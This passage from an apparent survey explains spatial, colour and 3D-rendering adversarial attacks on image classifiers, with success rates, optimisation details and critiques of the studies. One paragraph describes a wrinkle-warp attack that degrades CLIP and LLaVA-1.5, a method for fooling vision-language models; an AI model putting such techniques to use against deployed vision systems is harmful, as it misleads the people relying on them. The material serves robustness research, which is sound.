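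ADef differs from stAdv in its stopping rule as well. stAdv weighs the margin against smoothness in one long optimisation, while ADef takes a few large steps and stops at the first wrong label. Alaifari and colleagues counted a result as a success only if no pixel had moved by more than 3 pixels:

| Network | Success | Average largest displacement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 7.0 |
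| MNIST-B | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 4.2 |

As with the shifted "1", small displacements caused large changes in pixel values. In attacks on the two ImageNet networks, the most altered pixel in each image changed by an average of about a fifth of the brightness range.

Smoother flows made the attack harder. On Inception-v3, the success rate fell from 99.12% without a filter to 67.54% with a filter of standard deviation 8 pixels, and the largest displacement rose on average from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels. Alaifari and colleagues point out that the 3-pixel rule may be too strict for such flows, because a large displacement is harder to see when the surrounding pixels move too.

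### Soft penalties and hard bounds

A penalty such as stAdv's is soft. Uneven flows increase the loss but are still allowed, so the search can settle on a larger distortion if an image is hard to misclassify. The penalty's weight, τ, does not directly indicate how far the pixels will move. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues searched for τ values between 0.0005 and 0.05 that kept the deformation small, but the displacements were still about 19 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

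A hard bound fixes the set S of allowed flows in advance. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) limits both how far any pixel may move and how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ. The second limit is needed because moving each pixel independently by up to one pixel can visibly scramble a picture. By contrast, shifting the whole picture by 3 pixels produces a large displacement but no difference between neighbours. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) searches for one flow field that fools a network on many images. It replaces stAdv's penalty with a limit of 0.1 on neighbour differences because the penalty left the size of the distortion unclear.

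An attack can enforce a hard bound by clipping the flow after each step, as PGD does, or by building the bound into the formula for the flow. Aydin and colleagues built it into their attack, which moves an image's colours but not its brightness. They set each displacement to the tanh of an unconstrained variable, which keeps it between −1 and 1 pixel. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 88.8%. Some of the near-perfect success rates of unrestricted flow attacks therefore depend on the lack of a hard bound.

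Sun and colleagues put a hard bound on the flow, replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy and used ordinary PGD. They proved that the gradient of cross-entropy equals the gradient of a smoothed margin loss multiplied by the total probability of the wrong labels. Their steps use only the sign of each gradient component, so this scaling has no effect.

### Fooling the network is not finding the worst case

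A 99% success rate does not show that an attack found the highest loss, or even came close. Any wrong label counts as a success, and so many flows fool an undefended network that a mediocre search will find one. stAdv and ADef both stop trying to raise the loss once the label changes.

A search may cover only a small part of the allowed set. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues allowed displacements of up to 0.3 in their coordinates but used at most 15 steps of 0.001 each. Starting from zero, such a search can reach only 0.015, a twentieth of the limit. As with their affine attack, the resulting accuracy reflects a short search rather than the worst case within the allowed set.

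Ruoss and colleagues try to prove that no allowed flow changes an image's label. They compute the range of values each pixel can take, then use a verification program to follow these ranges through the network. On a small MNIST network trained with PGD, with movements of up to half a pixel in each direction, one verifier proved 76% of 100 test images safe. When neighbouring displacements could differ by at most 0.001, the figure rose to 89%. A faster but cruder verifier proved only 0% safe without this limit and 35% with it on the same network, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a fooling flow exists. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the share of images a verifier can prove safe and the share still classified correctly under an attack.

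Such proofs so far cover only small flows. *DeformRS* (2021) certifies networks that classify an image by the label they predict most often when it is randomly deformed. For free flow fields on CIFAR-10, it reached 60% certified accuracy at a radius of 2, measured as the Euclidean length of the entire flow. By that measure, shifting a whole 32×32 image by one pixel gives a flow of length 32.

### Do flow attacks move shapes?

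In the images that Sun and colleagues inspected, the flow attack mostly shuffled pixels within small regions and blurred them, whatever the value of τ, rather than bending a digit or tilting an aeroplane. They suggest that shuffling pixels where colours change sharply is already enough to fool the network, and that nothing in the optimisation makes distant pixels move together, as the formula for a rotation would.

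As with a rotation, the slopes are zero in flat areas, so the attack works mainly along edges. Xiao and colleagues observed that their flows were largest near the outlines of objects and sometimes ran in different directions along the same edge.

Sun and colleagues' evidence for the shuffling is visual, but their accuracy figures are consistent with it. On CIFAR-10, training on pixel attacks raised average accuracy under the flow attack from 9.34% to 72.29% but lowered accuracy under their affine attack from 57.28% to 18.94%. Flow attacks thus behaved more like pixel attacks than like rotations. The resemblance is limited, since Laidlaw and Feizi found that networks trained on stAdv remained very vulnerable to pixel attacks.

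Ruoss and colleagues showed that, for greyscale images, if the only limit is on how far each pixel may move, an allowed flow can produce any image within the pixel ranges they compute. Such a flow attack is therefore equivalent to a pixel attack in which each pixel has its own limits, wide near an edge and zero in a flat area.

Flow attacks are spatial because they only resample the image, but their effect is often closer to that of a pixel attack concentrated on edges. High accuracy under stAdv is therefore not evidence that a network can handle a tilted camera, and engineers who care about tilt need to test rotations separately.

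### Flow attacks in 2026

stAdv's objective is still in use. *ARMOR* (2026) includes it among several attacks on classifiers that separate real images from fake ones. Other recent work gives up the free flow field and steers the warp with a few numbers, which forces neighbouring pixels to move together.

In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) warp radar images of military vehicles by moving nine control points, and a smooth spline fills in the displacements between them. The centre point, where the vehicle is, can move less than the eight around it. Each update is a projected gradient step with momentum. Because they expected a single gradient to be noisy, they average the gradients from several warped copies. The attack succeeded on 78.62% of images on average across eight networks, compared with 72.95% for PGD on pixels. It has only 18 parameters, and its success rate is well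 below the 99% that free flows reach on photographs, although the different data and limits rule out a direct comparison.

Warps can also fool vision-language models, which connect images with text. *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) imitates wrinkles in paper or cloth. The attack adds together ripples of three sizes to form a height map, shifts each pixel in proportion to the map's local slope, and adjusts the brightness to match. CLIP labels an image by matching it to text, and the attack lowered the accuracy of four versions of it by 32 to 54 percentage points on 300 photographs. The same images also misled models that the search had never used, such as LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures and dropped from 68% correct answers to 45%.

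Hu and colleagues searched for warp settings with a genetic algorithm rather than gradients. They assumed an attacker without access to the model's weights, and argued that the random placement of the wrinkles makes the objective too irregular for stable gradient steps. The algorithm keeps the best of a small population of settings, recombines and mutates them, and tries up to 350 settings per image. The warp would allow gradients for most of its parameters, since the ripples are smooth functions and the sampler is bilinear, but not for the number of ripples, which must be a whole number.

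## How do attacks recolour an image with one differentiable mapping?

A recolouring attack leaves every pixel in place and applies one function to all the colours in the image, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColorAdv attack does this with tens of thousands of parameters. Later attacks use fewer, adjusting only a tone curve or a few sliders like those in photo-editing software.

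### A lattice of colours

A colour is three numbers, such as the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1, so all possible colours fill a cube. ReColorAdv places a regular lattice of points in this cube, and its parameters are the output colours at those points. Any other colour lies in a cell with a lattice point at each of its eight corners. Trilinear interpolation, the three-dimensional version of bilinear interpolation, maps that colour to a weighted average of the output colours at the eight corners.

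A greyscale image shows the same thing in one dimension. Put lattice points at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and suppose the attack has raised the output at 0.5 to 0.56 and lowered the output at 0.75 to 0.71. A pixel with brightness 0.6 lies 40% of the way from 0.5 to 0.75, so its new brightness is

0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.62.

The new brightness has slopes of 0.6 and 0.4 with respect to the two outputs. These slopes depend only on the pixel's original brightness, so they stay the same throughout the search. The interpolation adds no kinks to the loss because the position in the cell is fixed and only the values at the corners change. Rotation causes kinks at whole-number positions because it changes the position while the pixel values stay fixed.

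The slope of the loss with respect to the output θ_j at lattice point j adds up the contributions of all pixels:

dL/dθ_j = Σ w_ij · dL/dx′_i,

where w_ij is the weight of lattice point j in the new colour of pixel i. Pixels of the same colour have to share one change. If 60 of 100 identical pixels would raise the loss by getting brighter and the other 40 by getting darker, all equally strongly, a pixel attack gains from all 100. The recolouring gains only as much as 20 pixels could give it.

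That restriction is fairly loose because the lattice is fine. Laidlaw and Feizi's main version has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 parameters, which is 16 times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. For any given image, at least half of these parameters have no effect, because a 32×32 picture has at most 1,024 different colours, which together use at most half of the lattice points.

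### Limits and search

Laidlaw and Feizi limit how far each lattice point's output may move from its original colour, with a separate limit for each coordinate. Clipping these outputs also limits every other colour, because each colour's change is a weighted average of the changes at the corners of its cell. In red, green and blue (RGB), the limit is 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255 for a pixel attack.

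A limit alone would let the attack push two nearly identical shades in opposite directions. ReColorAdv therefore adds a smoothness penalty of the same form as stAdv's, but applies it between neighbouring lattice points instead of neighbouring pixels.

The attack minimises the margin by which the correct label's logit exceeds the highest other logit, cut off at zero, plus 0.05 times the penalty. The paper's formula is written for a chosen target label, and an attack that accepts any wrong label needs the opposite sign. The attack uses PGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's step size to its recent gradients. It takes 300 steps in tests and 100 during training, and returns the step with the lowest loss, which avoids ending on a bad last step. But as with stAdv, the objective does not reward raising the classifier's loss further once the label has changed.

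### Why the colour space matters

Equal distances in RGB can look very unequal to a person, and RGB does not separate brightness from hue. Distances in the CIELUV colour space roughly match perceived differences. Its L coordinate is lightness, while U and V together describe the colour. Laidlaw and Feizi show one photograph in which the RGB attack leaves bright green blotches, while the result of the CIELUV attack looks more natural.

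CIELUV also let them treat lightness differently from colour. With a fine lattice along L, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple, so they used 16 points along L and 32 along U and V. They scaled all three coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and limited each change to 0.06, which is 6 units of L. By their scaling formula, U and V can change by 12 units, though their text gives 3.

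The choice of colour space strongly affects how much the attack reduces accuracy. A network trained with TRADES, a method that penalises predictions that shift when pixels change slightly, classified 84.4% of untouched CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 81.3% under the RGB attack and 59.2% under the CIELUV attack.

HSV describes a colour by hue, saturation and value (brightness), with hue as an angle on a colour wheel. Laidlaw and Feizi found HSV awkward because the derivative of the conversion from RGB is highly discontinuous. For example, the greys (0.51, 0.50, 0.50), (0.50, 0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50, 0.51) are practically indistinguishable, but their hues are 0°, 120° and 240°. They replaced HSV with an approximation that maps colours into a six-sided pyramid instead of a cone.

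An attack that only shifts the hue can avoid the worst of these problems. The original image's hue is a constant, so the gradient passes only through the conversion from HSV back to RGB, which is continuous and has a kink every 60° of hue. The worse-behaved conversion, from RGB into HSV, matters when another attack has already altered the image, because that attack's gradient must pass through both conversions.

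In a side experiment on an undefended network, accuracy fell to 2.1% with the modified HSV, 4.4% with CIELUV and 8.2% with RGB. The modified HSV gave the strongest attack despite the trouble with derivatives, but each space allows a different set of recolourings, so the results don't show which space has the most useful gradients. Another variant replaced the lattice with a separate curve for each RGB channel. It still lowered accuracy to 9.3%, although three curves need only 75 parameters, compared with 46,875 for a lattice of the same resolution.

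### Recolouring alone and in combination

Laidlaw and Feizi also combined ReColorAdv with stAdv and with a pixel attack limited to 8/255. They applied the attacks one after another and optimised all the parameters together. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10, for ResNet-32 networks in the first three rows:

| Network | Untouched | Recolouring | Pixel | stAdv | Pixel + stAdv | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
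| Undefended | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on recolouring | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Trained on all three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 8.6% | 5.7% |

Recolouring alone breaks an undefended network, but it is the weakest of the three attacks in every row. It does not explain the often-quoted 3.6% for a network trained on all three attacks, since stAdv alone lowers that network's accuracy to 3.5%. Recolouring does contribute against TRADES, where adding it to the other two attacks lowers accuracy from 8.6% to 5.7%.

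The table also shows that the search does not always find the strongest attack. The combined attack can leave colours and pixel values unchanged and do only what stAdv does, so at its strongest it must be at least as strong as stAdv. Yet it was slightly weaker than stAdv on the third network. The gap was wider on a network trained on recolouring and pixel changes, which scored 2.7% under stAdv and 4.6% under all three attacks together. Running the search for 300 steps instead of 100 lowered the TRADES accuracy from 64.8% to 59.2% under recolouring and from 8.1% to 5.7% under the full combination.

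Converting images to greyscale before classification did not stop the attack. An undefended network's accuracy still fell from 88.3% to 4.1% with this conversion, so changes in brightness are enough to fool it.

### Colour curves

Photo editors have long adjusted colours by bending a curve that maps old brightness to new brightness. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, turned this tool into an attack called AdvCF. Each colour channel gets a curve made of K straight pieces of equal width, and the parameters θ₁ to θ_K set how much the curve rises over each piece. For a value x in piece k,

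F(x) = [θ₁ + … + θ_(k−1) + (Kx − (k − 1)) θ_k] / (θ₁ + … + θ_K).

With four pieces and all parameters at 0.25, the curve is a straight line and the image does not change. Doubling θ₃ to 0.5 makes the sum 1.25, so the four pieces rise by 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. A value of 0.6 is 40% of the way through the third piece and becomes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.56. Dividing by the sum makes the curve always run from 0 to 1, so its outputs stay in the valid range.

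The attack takes gradient steps of fixed length and clips every parameter to between 1/K and ε/K. The steepest piece can therefore rise at most ε times as fast as the flattest. Zhao and colleagues used 64 pieces and ε = 16 in their main experiments. They tuned the attacks they compared to fool unfamiliar networks about equally often. Against Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, their attack succeeded on 88.7% of images with 100 steps. ReColorAdv succeeded on 90.0% in the same test.

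They argue that limiting the curve itself allows a more systematic test than ReColorAdv, which they say controls colours only indirectly. This criticism is fair for ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty, but less so for its limit on colour changes, which Laidlaw and Feizi also apply directly to the parameters.

Every parameter is positive, so the curve always rises, and a pixel that was lighter than another in some channel stays lighter in that channel. *ALA* (2022), an attack that adjusts only the lightness curve, had a success rate about 10% below that of comparable attacks, which the paper attributes mainly to this fixed ordering. Its improved version lets the curve fall as well as rise, but loses some of the naturalness that made curves attractive.

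A setting of ε = 16 permits drastic edits that viewers may well notice. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate real and attacked photographs, and found that none of the three colour attacks they tested was imperceptible. The raters judged whether an image looked modified, and an image can look modified while its content is still clear.

Attacks still use filters with few parameters. *Almost for Free* (2026) optimises a small convolution filter, which computes each output pixel from a patch of the input. Two pixels of the same colour can therefore end up with different colours, so the filter is not a colour mapping.

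### Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, reduced recolouring to four numbers:

| Change | New value | Allowed δ |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | hue + δ | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | saturation × δ | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | each RGB value + δ | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | each RGB value × δ | 0.7 to 1.3 |

They also added a rotation of up to 10° and, in some tests, a pixel attack. Each component starts from a random δ, takes ten fixed-size steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, and passes its result to the next component.

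The order of the components matters, partly because each one clips its output to the valid range. For example, with a brightness change of +0.2 and a contrast factor of 0.7, a pixel value of 0.9 becomes 0.7 if brightness comes first, because the brightened value of 1.1 is clipped to 1 before the contrast change. If contrast comes first, the value falls to 0.63 and then rises to 0.83.

Four colour changes and a rotation can be applied in 120 different orders, and the choice of order has no gradient. Hsiung and colleagues therefore replaced the choice of one change at each position with a weighted mix of the outputs of all five. The loss is differentiable with respect to the weights, so the attack can adjust them using gradients and then convert them into a definite order. On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the five changes lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 59.7% in random order and to 44.2%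 in a learned order.

Changing hue alone lowered an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9%, and changing saturation as well lowered it to 45.8%. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on pixel attacks fell from 62.4% to 38.1% with hue alone and to 33.9% with both, so pixel training gave no protection here.

Training on pixel attacks had helped a great deal against ReColorAdv. Zhao and colleagues also found, on CIFAR-10, that the effect of this training depends on the colour attack. It raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 0.2% to 20.1%, but lowered accuracy from 7.4% to 0.7% under ColorFool, which shifts the colours of whole regions. A mapping with a fine lattice can treat similar shades differently, which brings it closer to a pixel attack, much like a free flow field. Broad colour shifts, like rotations, resemble pixel attacks less.

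### Gradients against random and grid search

Several colour attacks don't use gradients. ColorFool, by Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), draws random colour shifts, keeps them within natural ranges for sky, water and plants, and leaves people unchanged. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) uses a swarm of candidate settings to search for the red, green and blue strengths of a coloured light. It notes that gradient descent would succeed easily, but assumes the attacker has no access to the model's weights. Random sampling is also common in robustness testing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws hue shifts from the whole colour wheel and saturation factors between 0.1 and 1.9. This sampling measures typical damage rather than the worst case.

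Zhao and colleagues compared gradient search with random search on the same curves with the same limits. Random search was much weaker even with ten times as many tries. Adding pieces to the curve made gradient search stronger and random search weaker.

However, the random search was a weak baseline. It draws the rise of each piece independently, so with 64 pieces the high and low draws largely cancel out. At ε = 16, the midpoint of a random curve typically stays within about 0.03 of its starting value of 0.5, while a curve with the steepest allowed pieces in the lower half and the flattest in the upper half would raise it to 0.94. Drawing smoother curves at random would be a fairer test.

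Hsiung and colleagues compared the gradient attack with the grid search. They fixed one order for the four colour changes and the rotation, and gave the gradient attack ten steps per component and five restarts. It beat the grid with much less computation. The test does not isolate colour, because it includes rotation, and it does not separate the effect of using gradients from the effect of adjusting one parameter at a time. The grid tried all combinations of the five parameters, while the gradient attack adjusted them one at a time, which takes little computation with or without gradients.

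The gradient seems to contribute little when an attack adjusts only one parameter, such as hue. Hsiung and colleagues' formula gives a step size of 45° for a ten-step search over the full range of hues. Apart from any clipping at the ends of the range, the search can therefore reach only hues that are 45° apart. Trying eight evenly spaced hues would cover the colour wheel just as finely, with eight forward passes and no backward passes.

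### Is the loss smoother than for a rotation?

The loss should be smoother for colour changes than for rotations. Changing the brightness moves the image along a straight line in pixel space until some value reaches its limit, and ReColorAdv's RGB output is also linear in its parameters up to that limit. Within this range, any bumps in the loss must come from the network. A rotation moves the image along a curved path, and the sampler adds kinks.

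*TSS* (2020), a method for proving that a network withstands transformations, uses a bound on the interpolation error in its proofs for rotation and scaling. Adding a brightness change to either transformation does not change that bound.

With clipping, a pixel at 0.95 stops changing once brightness has increased by 0.05, and its slope is zero from then on. Different pixels reach the limit at different settings, so the loss has many small kinks. An overexposed area stops contributing to the gradient.

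Clipping is particularly odd for hue, because hue is an angle. Hsiung and colleagues' formula clips the shifted hue at 360°, which is red, so a shift of 180° would turn every blue and violet pixel red and make its gradient zero. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) wraps the angle around instead, so the same shift turns blue to yellow and preserves the gradient.

An ordinary image file stores each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding to those levels leaves no usable gradient, just like rounding to the nearest pixel, so a gradient attack has to search with unrounded values and round at the end. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues could round every candidate during the search because ColorFool needs no gradient. On a scale from 0 to 1, rounding moves a value by at most 0.002, far less than these attacks allow, but it can undo an attack that stops right where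 the label changes. Such an attack should check the label again on the rounded image.

The measurements so far do not settle the question. Hsiung and colleagues plotted searches from 20 random starts for each of the five changes and described the loss as highly complex and non-convex. When they let the attack continue past the first wrong label, its success rate fell by about 2%, so some searches found an error and then lost it. Rotation was one of the five changes, so it is hard to say how much of this comes from colour. Zhao and colleagues' attack beat random search, but that is also inconclusive because their curves have far more parameters than a rotation. A much more direct test would be to sweep hue or brightness densely and compare the results with an equally dense sweep of angle on the same images.

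## How do attacks change a 3D scene through a differentiable renderer?

The transformations so far all start from a finished picture. They can tilt a photograph of a school bus, but they cannot turn the bus itself, because the photograph does not show its far side. An attack on a 3D scene starts with a model of the bus, a light and a camera. A renderer, the program that draws the image, replaces the rotation or the colour curve, and the attacker searches over the scene's settings.

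The chain rule still applies, but the renderer now has to supply its second factor, dx′/dφ. A renderer that can do this is called differentiable. If the attacker changes the lighting, the derivatives are exact and take little compute. They are much harder to get right if the attacker changes an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation.

### From the scene to a pixel

Most 3D models are meshes, which describe a surface as a list of small triangles. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) splits drawing a pixel into two steps, choosing which triangle the pixel shows and computing the pixel's colour.

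To choose a triangle, the renderer projects the whole mesh onto the screen, finds the triangles that cover the pixel and keeps the one nearest the camera. This step, called rasterisation, returns the triangle's index in a list, which has no gradient because it is discrete.

Backpropagation passes straight through the colour calculation, which consists of matrix products and smooth formulas. The renderer averages the values stored at the triangle's three corners, weighted by how close the pixel is to each. It then combines the surface colour with the light and the surface normal, the direction in which the surface faces.

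### Why an edge has no slope

Suppose a white object ends at position 10.3 on a row of pixels, with black to its right. The pixel that spans 10 to 11 is 30% white, so a camera would record a brightness of 0.3. Moving the object right by 0.1 would raise the brightness to 0.4, a slope of 1 per pixel of movement.

A basic rasteriser checks only the pixel's centre, at 10.5. The centre is black whether the edge is at 10.3 or 10.4, so the slope is zero. When the edge passes 10.5, the pixel jumps to white, and the slope is zero again after that. Checking more points inside the pixel makes the picture smoother but does not help the gradient. With four points, the brightness rises in steps of 0.25, but each point still has a slope of zero.

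*GenDR* (2022), which describes a family of differentiable renderers, notes that even conventional renderers have a derivative at almost every setting, but that this derivative may not be meaningful. An attacker who backpropagates through an ordinary rasteriser will therefore get no error message. For a bus with lettering on its side, the gradients will be partly right because they capture how the lettering moves with the bus, but they omit changes in the bus's outline and in which of its parts hide others.

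Rotating a flat photograph avoids this problem. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, so an edge in the photograph becomes a short ramp, and nothing in a flat picture can move in front of anything else.

### Renderers that supply a slope

One remedy is to draw the image as usual but substitute a more useful slope in the backward pass. OpenDR, a renderer from 2014, computes this slope from differences between neighbouring pixels, so only pixels next to an edge can influence how it moves. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (2017), by Kato, Ushiku and Harada, lets more distant pixels influence the edge too. If a black pixel would turn white once the edge had moved 4 pixels, the method treats the change as gradual and assigns a slope of 1/4. It also takes into account whether the change would reduce the loss.

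The pixel's true slope in that case is zero, so this gradient suggests a direction to move but isn't the derivative of the loss. It is also incomplete. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) points out that neither renderer passes any gradient to a triangle's depth or to triangles hidden behind others, which include the ones about to come into view when a bus turns.

*Soft Rasterizer* changes the image instead. Every triangle contributes to a pixel with a weight that decreases gradually with the triangle's depth and its distance from the pixel on the screen. If the weight fell evenly from 1 to 0 over two pixels at an edge, it would change by 0.5 per pixel. Hidden triangles get small weights, so they also receive some gradient. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) describes a widely available library whose renderer computes gradients for all its inputs. Soft edges blur the picture, and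 a pose that fools a classifier on the blurred picture may not fool it on a sharp one, so an attacker has to check the result with an ordinary renderer.

Edge sampling keeps the image sharp and computes the missing slope directly. Besides the usual points inside each pixel, the renderer places sample points on the edges themselves. Each edge sample contributes the difference in brightness across the edge, times the speed at which the edge moves. In the example, that is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1, which is correct. Finding all the edges is slow, and the estimates are noisy unless the renderer takes many samples. Kato and colleagues report that a later method that avoids the edge search takes from a few seconds to tens of seconds to compute the gradients of one image. At ten seconds each, 100 attack steps would take about 17 minutes.

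Neural scene models do away with triangles. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours it meets:

pixel = Σ T_i · (1 − exp(−τ_i d_i)) · c_i

Here c_i is the colour at the i-th point on the ray, τ_i the density there, d_i the distance to the next point, and T_i the share of light that gets past all earlier points. Suppose a ray meets a thin white haze with τd = 0.7 in front of a solid black wall. The haze contributes 1 − exp(−0.7), or 0.50, and the wall contributes nothing. If the camera moves and τd drops to 0.6, the pixel darkens to 0.45. The change is gradual because no step in the sum is all-or-nothing. 3D Gaussian splatting, a newer and faster method, builds the scene from soft, overlapping blobs and has smooth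 gradients for much the same reason.

### Changing the light and the surface

An attack avoids the edge problem if it doesn't change the object's outline or the camera. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017), Zeng, Liu and colleagues used a renderer built as a neural network layer to vary the surface normals, illumination and material. Each pixel still showed the same spot on the object, so ordinary backpropagation worked.

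They attacked 233 images of everyday objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. Each attack took up to 120 steps using the sign of the gradient, and no pixel could change by more than 18 of its 255 levels. These are the success rates:

| What the attack changes | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 99.57% |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 88.41% |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 14.16% |
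| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% |
| Normals, illumination and material | 94.42% | 94.85% |

The normals stand out because each pixel has its own, so the attack can adjust the shading of each spot almost independently, whereas illumination and material affect the whole object. Free flow fields differ from rotations in the same way, as do fine colour lattices from broad hue shifts. The attack doesn't force neighbouring normals to fit together, so a successful set may not correspond to any surface anyone could build. This weakens the 95% figure as evidence about physical scenes.

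Zeng and colleagues also took finished pixel attacks and searched for normals, lights and materials that would produce the same images. The search barely reduced the mismatch. AlexNet still predicted the wrong label in only 8 cases, and it returned to the correct label in the vast majority.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, objected that a learned renderer inherits the biases of its training images, and that the attack using one took 12 minutes on average. They instead derived their gradients by hand from the physics of light, which they simplified by assuming that surfaces are matt, light bounces once, and the light sources are far away.

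Under these assumptions, the light arriving from all directions can be written as a sum of 49 fixed patterns on a sphere, called spherical harmonics, with one strength per pattern for each of red, green and blue. The colour of a pixel is then

I = ρ · Σ U_j · h_j(n),

where ρ is the surface colour, U_j the strength of pattern j, and h_j(n) a fixed function of the surface normal n. The slope for U_j is ρ · h_j(n), which does not depend on the current light at all. Changing the light therefore moves the image along a straight line in pixel space, as a brightness change does. Using only 49 patterns also keeps the light soft, because sharper patterns are not available to the attack.

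To change a shape, the attack moves the corners of the triangles in its mesh. Moving a corner perpendicular to its triangle tilts the normal, which changes the shading. In a triangle 0.02 units high, moving one corner by 0.002 units tilts the surface by nearly 6°. In a fine mesh, tiny movements can therefore visibly change the shading, and Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes to more than 10,000 corners before attacking them.

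The paper leaves out what happens when one triangle starts to hide another, on the grounds that small enough movements do not change visibility. This restricts the method to surface detail. It names visibility derivatives as future work that might lead to "adversarial poses".

### What the light and shape attacks achieved

The attacks usually needed fewer than ten steps, which took a few seconds. One made ResNet-101 classify a street sign as a water tower by changing only the lighting. When Liu and colleagues allowed only natural skylight, described by the sun's position and the haziness of the air, they still found lighting that fooled the classifier, but with more difficulty. When changes were held to the same limits, the gradient attack fooled the classifier more often than random changes did, for both lighting and shape.

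They then chose 500 views of an object that the network classified correctly, computed an attack from a few of them and tested it on all the others:

| Views used by the attack | Success of light | Success of shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

An adversarial change to the lighting keeps much of its effect as the camera moves, while an adversarial change to an object's shape loses nearly all of it. A real change in shape, such as a dented car bonnet, should be visible from many sides, so the shape attack seems to work more like a pattern painted for one viewpoint. Other researchers who study 3D attacks have compared it to changing the texture.

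Both lighting and shape attacks worked on other networks. Among 5,000 attacks computed on a ResNet, the lighting attacks fooled four other networks between 43.5% and 81.2% of the time, and the shape attacks between 40.1% and 71.1%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether such images help in training. They took 500 photographs of oranges in a laboratory, lit by patterns from a projector. Networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, labelled 4.6% of the 500 correctly. Adding 100 images rendered under random light to the training data raised accuracy to 40.4%, and adding 100 rendered under adversarial light instead raised it to 65.8%. Each figure is an average over five networks, and accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 77%. The gain of 25 points over random light is large, but the test covered only oranges in one laboratory.

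### Pose without a differentiable renderer

Zeng and colleagues switched to Blender for rotation and position. Blender is a free 3D graphics program that draws better images but supplies no gradients, so they estimated the gradients by finite differences for 14 settings: three each for the object's rotation, position and colour, and five for the lights.

Out of 102 images, the attack fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6, compared with 99 and 102 for a pixel attack given the same number of steps. In a similar test on a system that answers questions about pictures, the attack succeeded on 22 of 100. These low rates are weak evidence of how well networks handle unusual poses, because the objective penalised any visible change to the image, and a rotation of even a few degrees alters many pixels.

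Finite differences can capture changes at edges that backpropagation misses. Suppose a slightly slanted edge between white and black is 200 pixels long. If the object moves by 0.05 pixels, the edge passes the centres of about 10 pixels, and each of them flips completely. Dividing 10 by 0.05 gives 200 units of brightness per pixel of movement, which is the correct slope for the row as a whole. Backpropagation differentiates each pixel separately and gets zero for all 200. The finite difference is noisy because it depends on which pixels happen to flip, but it includes the effects of the outline moving and of parts coming into view.

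### Strange poses of familiar objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, dropped the demand that the change be invisible and let objects take any pose within the camera's view. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, each from an ImageNet class connected with traffic, such as a fire engine, a park bench or a traffic light. A pose has six parameters: sideways, vertical and depth position, plus yaw, pitch and roll. (Yaw turns a bus on the spot, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side.)

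Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the objects from ordinary viewpoints. In random poses, it recognised the median object only 3.09% of the time, with rates ranging from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. Random poses can place an object upside down or very far away, and Alcorn and colleagues themselves consider labelling an object in every possible pose an ill-posed task. The 3.09% is therefore not a robust accuracy in the usual sense.

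Small changes to a pose can also cause errors. For poses that the network got right, the smallest change to a single parameter that caused an error was typically 10° of yaw, 8° of pitch, 9° of roll or a sideways shift of 2 pixels.

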